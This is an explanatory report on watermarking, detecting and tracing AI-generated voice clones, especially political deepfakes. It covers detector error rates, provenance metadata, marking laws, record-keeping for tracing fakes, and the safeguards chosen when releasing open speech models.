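Many watermarks have no separate signal for "present" or "absent". The provider hides a known string of bits in the audio, and the detector reads a string from a suspicious clip and counts how many bits agree. Suppose the string has 32 bits and the detector requires at least 28 to match. In unmarked audio, each bit should agree half the time by luck, like a coin toss. Of the 2³² possible strings, 41,449 agree with the provider's in at least 28 places, so the chance of a false alarm is:

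41,449 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00000965

That is about 1 in 100,000, or roughly 97 false alarms in 10 million unmarked clips. The provider can reduce the number by requiring more matching bits, but it then misses more marked clips that compression or noise has damaged. The last three columns below show the share of marked clips found when each bit has a 95%, 90% or 80% chance of being read correctly, independently of the others:

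| Matching bits required | False alarms in 10 million unmarked clips | Found at 95% | Found at 90% | Found at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | About 2,700 | 99.9% | 96% | 54% |
| 28 | 97 | 98% | 79% | 20% |
| 30 | 1 | 79% | 37% | 3% |
| 32 | Almost none | 19% | 3% | 0.1% |

Moving from 28 bits to 30 removes nearly all the false alarms, but the detector then finds 37% of moderately damaged clips, down from 79%.

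The right threshold depends on who is checking. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that processes a billion clips a day. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, its staff would have to review a million clips every day, so it needs a strict threshold. A reporter with one suspicious recording can accept a threshold of 26 bits, since a false alarm rate of about 1 in 3,700 is small compared with the other doubts about an anonymous clip.

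The table also helps interpret research papers, which often report the average share of bits that a detector reads correctly. *MelShield* (2026), a paper on marking speech during generation, reports this average for a 32-bit message. Under the 28-bit rule, a detector with an average of 90% misses about one clip in five. An average of 50% is no better than guessing.

Real detectors can produce more false alarms than the coin-toss calculation predicts. San Roman and colleagues warn that many decoders never encountered unmarked audio during training, so their error rates depend on which message the provider chooses. A provider should therefore measure false alarms on real recordings. False alarms also become more likely as the number of valid messages grows, just as a longer blocked-voice list produces more false matches. If the detector accepted any of 1,000 strings, one for each customer,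 the false alarm rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

### What Google has and hasn't published about SynthID

Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs have adopted SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind. Google has described the audio version only in outline. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the FAQ for Google's public detector, the mark sits in the frequency components of the sound and the detector flags the segments that carry it. ElevenLabs adds that each file gets its own pattern.

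Google does not appear to have published the audio detector's design, the length of any hidden message, the threshold or any error rates. It has published more about the image version, in the paper *SynthID-Image* (2025). According to Rijo, the paper's main result is that one variant found 99.72% of the marked images under the worst of the tested alterations, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The next best method found 83.37%. Google ran that test itself, and results for images are very weak evidence of how well the audio detector works on a voice over a phone line.

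Developers have a reasonable case for keeping a watermark detector's parameters private. San Roman and colleagues concluded that they can safely publish how they train a watermark but should withhold the finished detector, because people who have it can remove the mark much more easily. Google could still publish how often SynthID survives a phone call, because that wouldn't reveal how it works.

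The amount of marked audio is large in any case. By Google's count, SynthID had marked 60,000 years of audio by May 2026.

### Signed metadata

Provenance metadata is an alternative to watermarking. The provider's software records how it made the file and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature, which will not match if the file has since been changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group.

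A valid signature is stronger evidence than a watermark because it can't arise by chance. The signed record can also name the company, the model and the time of generation. A watermark usually reveals much less. When OpenAI's checker finds SynthID in an audio file, for example, it may leave the model and the time blank, according to OpenAI's *Content provenance*.

Metadata is a weak safeguard because it is stored in the file alongside the audio, not in the sound itself. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, downloads and file format changes can remove it. A phone call doesn't transmit a file at all, so signed metadata on the fake Biden recording could have reached the company that placed the calls but not the voters who received them.

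OpenAI's checker looks for signed metadata only in images, so checking its speech apparently relies on the watermark. ElevenLabs lists C2PA credentials, a form of signed metadata, among its tools. In Fletcher, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, the company also suggests that watermarks and metadata could be combined. If a file had lost its metadata, a detector could read the watermark, look up the original record and attach it again.

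### Who marks speech, and who can check it

Google's position is the simplest. It marks all audio from its speech model Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*.

OpenAI watermarked the audio from Voice Engine, its early voice-cloning system. Since July 31, 2026, it has added SynthID watermarks to "supported audio" from GPT-Live, both in ChatGPT Voice and through the API. It hasn't defined "supported", and it warns that some of its output carries no signal.

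ElevenLabs started watermarking in late June 2026, with text-to-speech by free users. Voice cloning had required a paid account when outsiders tested it, so unless ElevenLabs had since made it free, this first phase would have marked preset voices and missed clones, including those of politicians. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* also mentions "select paid features" and says the company planned to extend the watermark to every subscription during July. ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have announced that it finished. Its current documentation, *Audio detector*, says that speech from other companies' models sold through its site generally has no watermark.

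Each of the three companies now offers a detector that the public can use. After more than a year of limited testing, Google opened its detector to everyone on October 7, 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

| Detector | Google's speech | OpenAI's speech | ElevenLabs' speech | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Yes | Yes | No | Anyone who signs in, with a daily limit |
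| OpenAI's verification tool | No | Yes | No | Public; the API takes clips of up to 60 seconds |
| ElevenLabs' Audio Detector | No | No | Yes | Free with an account |

Google's detector also covers the chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The list doesn't include ElevenLabs, even though it announced SynthID as a partnership with Google DeepMind, so the two companies evidently use separate detectors. A reporter who receives a suspicious clip therefore has to upload it to at least two detectors. If neither finds a watermark, the clip may still come from a company outside these arrangements.

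A positive result also needs careful interpretation. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writes that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file, but Google says that AI probably generated or edited it. A campaign that cleaned up a noisy but genuine recording with an AI tool that adds watermarks could therefore get a positive result for words the candidate really said. An authorized clone, such as the one Jennifer Wexton used in Congress, would also test positive if its provider marked it, because the watermark identifies the tool regardless of consent.

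If ElevenLabs' detector finds no watermark, it runs an older passive detector, so a positive result can come from either method. The company says the older detector has 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified ElevenLabs audio, but that it can miss modified audio. Anyone who wants to publish an accusation based on a positive result should know which method produced it.

All three companies limit how people can use their detection tools. Google bans automated bulk checks and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. OpenAI sets strict rate limits and forbids repeated queries meant to defeat the watermark. These limits protect the detector, but they also keep a phone company or small platform from screening everything it carries unless it negotiates more access.

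### Compression, phone lines and re-recording

For AudioSeal, San Roman and colleagues tested each kind of edit on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips. Since half the clips were marked, guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Edit | AudioSeal's accuracy | WavMark's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% |
| AAC compression | 100% | 100% |
| Removal of high frequencies | 99% | 50% |
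| EnCodec compression | 98% | 51% |
| Average over all conditions | 96% | 85% |

The usual compression for music and podcasts is therefore not a major obstacle to either system. However, some edits caused failures that are not visible in the average, and under the worst edit AudioSeal was right only 61% of the time. The researchers also chose the best threshold separately for each edit. A detector in real use has to use one threshold, because nobody knows in advance how a clip has been edited.

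Phone lines carry little sound above about 3,400 hertz, so removing high frequencies is the edit that most resembles a call. AudioSeal's 99% for this edit contrasts with the results in a later test. *P2Mark* (2025) reports that AudioSeal, WavMark and its own method all did poorly under such a filter and under white noise. The most likely explanation is that the second test used a harsher filter. Either way, a single figure for "filtering" doesn't show whether a watermark survives a call.

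Tests with actual phone codecs, the programs that compress speech for a call, are rarer. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) presents a system for smartphones and tests it with four codecs, including G.711, the standard for landline calls, and Opus, which many internet calls use. The watermark survived the codecs that preserve more of the sound, but strong compression weakened it substantially. In a separate test, the system detected only 93% of marked clips even in clean audio, and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. At that rate, 10 million unmarked clips would produce 100,000 false alarms, compared with 97 in the 28-bit example.

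Neural codecs, which break speech down into compact codes and rebuild it from them, are a newer problem. The rebuilt speech sounds the same, but the codec may not preserve an inaudible watermark. AudioSeal's 98% may overstate its robustness, because its networks follow the design of one such codec, EnCodec. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) found that their own watermark faded more gradually than AudioSeal or WavMark when speech went through EnCodec repeatedly or at a low bitrate. *CRAW* (2026) describes the gap between benchmark results and real use as substantial.

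Researchers have tried two ways to make watermarks survive neural codecs. One is to include the codecs among the distortions used in training. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that the choice of codec matters a great deal, and that training with two recent codecs together gave promising results on codecs not used in training. The other is to mark the audio tokens as the model generates them, by slightly raising the probability of certain tokens. The detector then checks for a surplus of those tokens. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested a watermark of this kind with eight rounds of compression by an unfamiliar low-bitrate codec. The detector still found more than half the marked speech in 12 of 14 combinations of model and codec. That is impressive after such heavy damage, but a reporter would still miss a large share of the fakes.

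Re-recording damages watermarks more than any other ordinary change to the audio. It happens whenever someone plays a voicemail aloud and films it with another phone, which is how many private recordings reach social media. Wen and Innuganti (2025) tested nine watermarking schemes, and most returned nearly random bits after re-recording. None withstood every distortion in the study.

Deliberate watermark removal has also succeeded in tests. San Roman and colleagues raised the error rate of AudioSeal's detector by about 80% when they had access to it, and the speech still sounded good. Without access, their attempts noticeably damaged the sound.

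ElevenLabs is more confident. Fletcher writes that its watermarks remain when people trim a clip, speed it up, compress it or convert it to another file type. He also reports a high detection rate with few false alarms, but gives no figures. Published research makes the claim about file conversion quite believable, but gives much less support for watermarks surviving phone calls or re-recording, which ElevenLabs doesn't mention. Google is more cautious about the same technology and warns in its FAQ that heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate.

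ElevenLabs also claims that nobody can copy its watermark onto audio it didn't generate. If somebody could, a politician's allies might add the mark to a genuine but embarrassing recording and then use it as proof that the recording was fake. San Roman and colleagues name this kind of forgery as a threat but tested only removal. ElevenLabs has published no test of forgery either, so a newsroom should not treat a detected watermark as conclusive proof that a recording is fake when a politician wants to disown it.

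### The marking laws

The European Union has legally required marking since August 2, 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect that they are artificial. Deployers, those who use an AI system in their work, must disclose when content is a deepfake. If a campaign commissioned an ad in an opponent's cloned voice, the voice provider would have to mark the audio and the campaign would have to disclose the deepfake.

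A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Its final version appeared on June 10, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign the code commit to combining digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and face penalties if they break it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet the marking duty, so a provider with an older model should check whether and in what form that delay became law.

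The deadline probably explains why ElevenLabs and OpenAI both began in the summer of 2026. Fletcher mentions the growing number of places that require machine-readable marks, and OpenAI has said it extended its marking to text in the EU to comply with the act.

Article 50 also requires marks to be interoperable as far as technically feasible. The three detectors mostly do not check for one another's watermarks, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Google can already read OpenAI's mark, so the remaining obstacles are presumably as much commercial as technical, and European regulators would have good grounds to press the companies on interoperability.

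China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require two kinds of label, one for people and one for software. For audio, the label for people can be a spoken notice or a recognizable sound pattern at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, or a visible notice in the app. Files that users can download must also carry this label. The label for software is metadata that identifies the provider and the item. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A provider may leave out the label for people at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labeling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

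People can hear a spoken notice that a voice is AI-generated without using a detector, so the notice can reach someone on the phone. If a dishonest user cuts out the notice, the watermark may still be in the remaining audio.

### A suspicious call

A watermark doesn't help a voter during a robocall, because ordinary phones don't check calls for watermarks and the public detectors accept only files. A voter who gets the message as a voicemail can save it and upload it to a detector, but by then the recording has gone through the calling company's equipment, at least one phone codec and the voicemail system. Saving the file directly at least avoids re-recording it.

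If detectors find no watermark in a recording, that is only weak evidence that it is genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all suspicious political voicemails are fake, that 60% of the fakes come from tools that watermark their speech, and that half of those watermarks survive the phone line. In a sample of 200 voicemails, detectors would find 30 of the 100 fakes. The remaining 170 messages would include 70 fakes, so the chance that a message with no detected watermark is fake would fall only from 50% to 41%. A detected watermark, however, would be very strong evidence that AI had generated or altered the recording.

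Voters therefore benefit from a watermark mostly when other people check for it. In New Hampshire, the news that ElevenLabs had suspended the account came only after the primary. If the recording had carried a readable watermark, a reporter with a saved voicemail could have confirmed on Monday that it came from ElevenLabs, and voters might have heard about it before the polls opened.

Checking the file before the calls would have been better still. Voice Broadcasting, the company that placed them, received the recording over the internet, before any phone line had damaged the audio. OpenAI now lets developers build its checker into their own software. A calling company could use such a check to hold any watermarked recording until the client proves that the speaker agreed. The check would miss recordings made with tools that add no watermark, but it would run when the watermark is easiest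 to read and before any voter hears the message.

Some researchers use watermarks to authenticate genuine callers. *CallShield* (2026) embeds a short coded message in live speech and uses error correction and repetition to cope with a poor line. A candidate's office could in principle prove its identity this way, and voters wouldn't have to rely on forgers using tools that mark their output. Both ends of the call would need compatible software, however, and until most voters have it, they could not infer anything from a missing mark about who was speaking.

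## Identifying a fake and tracing its maker

A suspicious clip with no detectable watermark may still be fake. A reporter, campaign or platform then has to combine weaker evidence from passive detectors, recordings of the real speaker, and the logs of whichever company might have generated the audio.

### Getting the best copy

Each repost can compress the audio again and remove traces that an analyst needs, so staff should save the earliest version they can find, note who posted it and when, and ask the source for the original file and any longer recording. They should run the watermark detectors on that copy before anyone trims or converts it.

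Newsrooms should also leave the noise in a recording they are checking, because removing it could make a detector label a genuine recording as fake. *AUDDT* (2025), a benchmark of audio detectors, reports that its test detector labeled 82% of real recordings as fake after software had enhanced them. The speaker and the words were unchanged, but the detector reacted to traces of the neural network that had cleaned up the sound.

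### Passive detectors outside the laboratory

A passive detector learns from labeled examples of real and synthetic speech, then scores each new clip. The best ones are almost perfect on laboratory recordings. Neural Defend reports in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) that the detector it sells has an equal error rate of 0.14% on a standard research collection.

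Detectors have long performed worse on audio from the internet than on laboratory data. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that detectors with 99% accuracy in the laboratory had equal error rates above 50% on outside data, which is worse than guessing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) later tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. Open-source detectors lost about half their AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real clip. A detector that started near 100% would fall to about 50%, which is little better than guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

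Both the detectors and the speech models have changed since then, but newer tests still find large gaps in detection. The detector tested in *AUDDT* averaged about 71% accuracy across collections of fake speech and did little better than chance on speech recorded outside studios. Its training carried over to closely related languages but not to unrelated ones. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026) tested detectors on Brazilian political speech. The share of fakes they caught varied widely with the speech model and with how much of a clip was fake. After the researchers added noise, 22.2% of the fakes that had been caught went undetected.

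Müller and Choong's detector did much better than this on a wide range of modern speech systems, but a reporter can't tell from that result how well it would do on a noisy voicemail.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant test of detectors on real political fakes, but it left out audio-only clips. It used 232 images and 173 videos from social media. The best detectors from universities and government had an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, possibly because their makers keep updating them.

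Such a test is difficult to build because somebody has to know which clips are fake. *Fake Speech Wild* (2025) draws on 128 accounts on four Chinese social media sites. Such accounts tend to use only real or only synthetic voices, so the researchers could screen each account and then check its clips by hand. Political forgers rarely post from accounts that can be sorted this way. A collection of political fakes therefore consists of clips that somebody has already exposed, and it probably contains too many that are easy to detect.

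*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that detectors fail to generalize for two structural reasons. The first is the number of conditions a detector has to cover. With 20 speech models, 10 languages and 10 kinds of compression, for example, there are 2,000 combinations, and each new model adds another 100. The second is that real and synthetic speech increasingly overlap as the models improve and compression blurs the remaining differences. More training data helps with the number of conditions but not with the overlap. The paper's measurements come from only one detector, although it was the best performer in an earlier comparison.

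Accuracy also varies widely between detection tools. In an NPR experiment carried by Michigan Public (2024), Pindrop's detector got all but three clips right, while another company's got about half wrong. When PolitiFact tried four free tools on the fake Biden robocall in 2024, only one flagged it. Podonos, an independent leaderboard that keeps its test answers secret from vendors, now makes comparison easier, and grew from eight detectors in May 2026 to 28 by November. Buyers still need to know how often a high-ranking detector is wrong on the kind of audio they receive.

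Detectors usually report a percentage, which is easy to misread. One company told NPR that it treats any clip that scores 60% or more as AI-generated. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the clips checked are fake. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips. If a newsroom checks 100 clips and 20 are fake, the detector will flag 18 fakes and eight real clips, so almost a third of its flags will be wrong.

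Running a second detector helps less than it seems to, because two programs trained on similar data may fail on the same noisy clip.

### One company's classifier

Since 2023, ElevenLabs has offered a free AI Speech Classifier that checks whether a clip contains speech from ElevenLabs' own models. Different speech models leave different traces, so a classifier trained on one company's output may not detect speech from another company's models.

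If ElevenLabs' software produced 30 out of 100 fakes, the company's passive detector would identify 24 of them at the 80% recall it reports for unmodified audio, and return a negative result for the other 76 fakes. A negative result therefore mostly suggests that the clip came from somewhere else or that someone edited it. This matters for Comprova, a coalition of 42 Brazilian media organizations, because ElevenLabs has promised to train its members to use the detector alongside other tools.

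### Asking a chatbot

Many people will ask a chatbot instead. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, generated false election material and asked popular chatbots whether it was authentic. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, as Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

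Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, called the chatbots "uniformly bad" at the task in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. He said they sometimes described AI-generated images as photos taken by real people. He gave no separate result for audio, and his examples were images and documents, so the study is only weak evidence about how chatbots handle voice clones.

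A California law that took effect in August requires companies to put provenance data in the images they generate. Most chatbots don't check for this data, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). Norden said only Gemini read the metadata and improved as a result. Its answers were also better than a confident guess, because they told users what it had found and advised them to check other sources.

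### Comparing the voice with known recordings

Analysts can also compare the clip with genuine recordings of the speaker. If the voices clearly differ, the clip is probably not that person, but if they match, it could be either genuine or a good clone. The comparison also helps find splices, since an analyst who locates the original speech can show which words the forger moved.

In November 2024, India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted four voice notes in which the opposition politicians Supriya Sule and Nana Patole seemed to ask for cash in exchange for bitcoins. A TrueMedia.org detector used by the fact-checkers at BOOM flagged three of the clips, according to Newslaundry's *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule and Patole* (2024). The Wire, an Indian news site, got the same result, but it used the same detector, so its check adds almost no further evidence.

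The Wire's other check, which compared the voices with interviews on YouTube, was more informative. None of the voices matched, according to Candid.Technology's *BJP peddles AI generated audio clips to defame opposition leaders*. The comparison included the fourth clip, which was only five seconds long and probably too short for the detector. A deputy chief minister of the state said he recognized both politicians' voices, but his word is poor evidence because the clips hurt his opponents.

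### From a clip to an account

To find out who made a fake, an investigator has to ask the likely provider to search its records, because detectors and voice comparisons can't identify the maker. The investigator may not know which tool the forger used, so it makes sense to send the clip to several companies at once.

A provider can search in several ways, depending on what it has kept:

| Record | How staff find the account | Main weakness | What it exposes about honest customers |
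|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the watermark | Read the code and look it up | Editing or a phone line can destroy it | Little |
| Script or transcript | Search for the words | Common phrases match many customers | Everything they have made the voice say |
| Audio fingerprint, a compact summary of the sound | Compare it with the clip's fingerprint | Heavy noise or editing changes it | Little without the audio |
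| Speaker embedding of each clone | Look for clones of the same person | Soundalikes, or several clones of one politician | Biometric data |

A clip's words are often the easiest thing for a provider to search for, because they survive compression and re-recording. Few other customers would have submitted text containing the New Hampshire script's advice to "save your vote for the November election." In voice conversion, the user speaks instead of typing, so the provider could search for the words only if it had made a transcript.

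None of these searches works after the provider has deleted the records. ElevenLabs says its systems are designed to trace content to the account that made it, but its description of its election safeguards gives no retention period. In New Hampshire, keeping records for a week would have been enough, because the magician made the recording the day before the calls and ElevenLabs had suspended the account by the following Friday. In Slovakia, news that a prosecutor would investigate came more than five months after the fake appeared. By then, a provider that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no records left to search.

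A provider that finds no match should say which products and dates it searched. Otherwise, "We found no record" could mean either that its tools didn't generate the clip or that it no longer has the records needed to tell.

If the forger used an app built on another company's speech model, the provider's log may lead only to the app's developer. Tracing the forger then depends on the developer's records of its own users. A voice provider's contract could require developers to keep these records.

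### False names and the wrong person

Tracing a fake to an account may not identify the person who made it. Someone can sign up with a false name, a disposable email address and a stolen payment card. The provider may then have only IP addresses, device details and login times, which police can sometimes connect to a person with help from other companies. The account may also belong to an innocent customer whose password was stolen.

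Even if an account is registered under a false name, the provider can use it to connect several fakes to one user, and can suspend it and disable its clones. Verifying identity at sign-up would tie accounts more reliably to real people, but it would also deter people with good reasons for anonymity and give thieves more documents to steal. A reasonable compromise is to require stronger proof of identity only from customers who clone a voice, since a preset voice is much less useful for impersonation.

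Platform records, by contrast, identify the person who uploaded the clip. After fake videos of the Indian actor and politician Vijay appeared in 2026, police asked Meta for account details and upload logs, according to press reports relayed by DuckDuckGoose's *The Vijay Deepfake Spoke Hindi Because Tamil Nadu Was Not the Target*. Police said many of the accounts appeared to be based in Pakistan, where Indian investigators have little power to investigate further.

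Reporters have less access to information than police. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, calls the origin of robocalls a "global blind spot" for reporters. The FCC traced the New Hampshire robocalls within ten days because it could issue a subpoena.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

Most customers' logs contain advertisements and audiobook chapters, but the log of someone like Jennifer Wexton, who speaks through a clone, could contain private conversations with her family and doctors. A thief, a curious employee or a government could learn far more from it than the provider needs to investigate a fake.

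A provider can reduce this risk by keeping fingerprints and account numbers longer than scripts, and by letting only a few trained staff search them. When it receives a credible complaint, it can preserve the matching records and delete the rest on schedule. Customers who use a clone as their everyday voice should be able to have their scripts deleted quickly once the provider has verified their identity. This leaves a small gap in tracing, but these customers are easy to identify.

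The provider also should not reveal a customer's name just because someone sends in a clip. Otherwise, a politician could identify a critic by complaining about an alleged fake. The provider can tell a reporter that its software made the recording and release the customer's name only under a court order.

### The Thiagarajan recordings

The opposite error is to dismiss a real recording as fake. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, the BJP's leader in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second clip of a voice like that of the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, accusing members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called it "machine-generated". Days later Annamalai released a clearer, 56-second clip, and the minister accused a "blackmail gang" of fabricating audio (The South First, *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio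 a ‘deepfake’*, 2023).

For Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), the human rights group Witness arranged three independent analyses:

| Analysts | Noisy clip | Clearer clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia | Inconclusive | Authentic, with 87% confidence from its software |
| University of Naples Federico II | Authentic at first, then less similar, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
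| Reality Defender | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

The teams' agreement on the clearer clip is fairly strong evidence because they used different methods. The Naples researchers compared the clip with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's public speeches. DeepMedia argued that no speech system of the time could easily produce English with that southern Indian accent so well. Reality Defender pointed to broken sentences, filler words and changes in emotion. The last two arguments would be much weaker today because speech models have improved greatly since 2023.

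The result for the clearer clip doesn't settle whether the noisy one is real. A forger could release a fake alongside a genuine recording to make both seem credible. The original files would have helped more than another detector, but Thiagarajan noted that nobody had claimed to be the source.

Researchers call the advantage that politicians gain from such doubts the "liar's dividend". In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Adam Rose of the Starling Lab for Data Integrity warns that it can also undermine trust in real images. The public may be receptive to false denials, since Müller and Choong's players often mistook real recordings for fakes.

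Sam Gregory, who directs Witness, told Rest of World that his organization was seeing more synthetic media and more false claims that real media was fake. In one case, social media users suspected that a recording of the Sudanese commander Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo was AI-generated because he was rumored to be dead. An analysis arranged by Witness found that the recording was very likely authentic.

### Publishing the result

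A published finding should state separately whether the voice is synthetic, whether the person said the words, and who made the clip. An authorized clone can read a politician's real statement, and a forger can splice genuine speech into a sentence nobody said. The finding should also identify the copy the analysts tested, name their tools and report any disagreement. The two Thiagarajan recordings should each get their own verdict.

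Close to an election, a newsroom that waits for certainty can leave a fake unanswered until after the vote. It can instead publish what it knows and update it later. Full Fact's headline on the Sadiq Khan clip said there was "no evidence" that it was genuine, which warned readers without claiming to have proved how someone made it. A newsroom should not name a suspected maker until other evidence supports the account record, because in New Hampshire that record pointed to a magician who, according to Kramer, didn't know what the recording was for.

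## Releasing a model that anyone can run

When someone clones a voice with a downloaded model, the developer has no account or log to search. The developer also can't recall the model's weights (its trained parameters), because downloaded copies keep working. Any limits the developer wants to put on the model therefore have to be in place before it is released.

### Which safeguards survive

Consent checks, blocked-voice lists and most watermarks are separate programs that run before or after the model. Anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. Many people run models with software that somebody else wrote, so they may omit these safeguards without meaning to. The license still applies, but it deters only people who respect it or expect to be caught.

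Safeguards trained into a model's weights stay in every copy that the developer releases. They can be refusals, an inability to imitate certain speakers (created through speaker unlearning), or a watermark that the model generates as part of the speech, as in P2Mark. Further training can weaken all of these, and speaker unlearning has worked well only for small numbers of voices. Withholding part of the model is a stronger safeguard because users would have to rebuild that part.

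Developers have made very different choices:

| Model | What the developer published | Control left after release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Voicebox, Microsoft's VALL-E 2 | Research papers only | Full, unless others rebuild the model |
| Microsoft's VibeVoice-TTS | Code and two sizes of model, later partly withdrawn | None over existing copies |
| Resemble AI's Chatterbox | Full cloning model and watermarking code | The watermark, if the user keeps it |
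| Mistral AI's Voxtral TTS | Speech model and 20 preset voices, without the encoder | The public version can't clone from a recording |
| Mistral AI's Voxtral 3 | No public download | Full |

### Withholding and withdrawing

In 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a speech model that could copy voices, but kept the model and its code private "because of the potential risks of misuse", according to The Independent. Microsoft likewise kept VALL-E 2, a voice-cloning model it described in 2024, as a research project. A developer that withholds a model keeps every control over it, but a published paper can help others build their own version. Kim and colleagues ran their 2025 unlearning experiments on a VoiceBox model, presumably one they had built from Meta's description.

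Withholding a model also has a downside for legitimate users. Someone like Jennifer Wexton may well prefer running a model on her own laptop to using the service of a company that keeps logs.

A year after withholding VALL-E 2, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. According to the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft published the model on August 25, 2025, and announced on September 5 that it had found people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not describe the misuse, so it is unclear whether anyone had cloned a public figure.

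Microsoft first said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", but no developer could be confident of that once people had downloaded the model. Users had put a backup online before Microsoft posted that notice, and others later re-uploaded the larger of the two models. The current notice omits the condition and says only that Microsoft has removed the code.

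Microsoft's withdrawal was incomplete. Its documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, marks the larger model as disabled but still links to the smaller one. The re-uploaded model's description lists a watermark and a log of requests among Microsoft's safeguards, but the log can't record what people do on their own computers.

In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model for live speech with a range of ready-made voices, and it has since added more. In 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed about 649,000 downloads for this model and 35,000 for the remaining VibeVoice-TTS model. The figures suggest plenty of demand for open speech models that come with ready-made voices, although automated systems account for some downloads and the two models do different jobs.

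### Releasing with a watermark

Resemble AI publishes Chatterbox, a family of voice-cloning models, under the MIT license, which lets people use and change the software almost without restriction. The version it released in June 2026 covers 25 languages. The announcement, Resemble AI's *Chatterbox Multilingual v3 TTS with embedded watermarking for 25 languages* (2026), says the software watermarks all speech by default, even when it runs on a user's own computer. It also mentions the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content, which applies to open-source systems too.

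Resemble AI says removing the watermark is "explicitly against the intended use", but the MIT license does not prohibit it. In the sample code for another version, Resemble AI's *chatterbox turbo ONNX*, watermarking is an optional step after the model produces the speech. One public copy of Chatterbox omits watermarking because its maintainer wanted to make the software lighter and saw no need for it. People who install that copy may therefore produce unmarked speech without having decided to.

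Marking the model's output by default is still worthwhile. It barely inconveniences honest users, and it marks audio made by forgers who never look at the code. But a developer shouldn't rely on it to identify more careful forgers.

### Releasing without the encoder

The French company Mistral AI released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. In *Voxtral TTS*, Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2026) describe a system that clones a voice from three seconds of speech and announce that they are publishing its weights. Readers could easily take this to mean that anyone can download the cloning system they tested.

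The public version of Mistral AI's Voxtral speech model lacks the encoder that turns a reference recording into the tokens the model needs. Trying to clone a voice with it produces an error message, according to *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, which is software for running such models. Users get 20 preset voices, and the model's page, Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, directs anyone who wants another voice to the company's online service.

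On that page, Mistral AI makes users responsible for avoiding misuse but doesn't present the omission as a safety measure. The reason may be commercial, since the company can charge for custom voices. Whatever the reason, a forger who downloads the public model can't simply give it a recording of a senator to clone. The omission is best understood as a substantial obstacle, but Liu and colleagues report no test of how hard it would be for outsiders to restore the missing ability.

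This kind of release could also suit people who want privacy. In principle, the developer could check a customer's consent, encode her voice once, and send her the result as an extra preset voice. She could then generate speech in her own voice on her own computer, without being able to clone anyone else.

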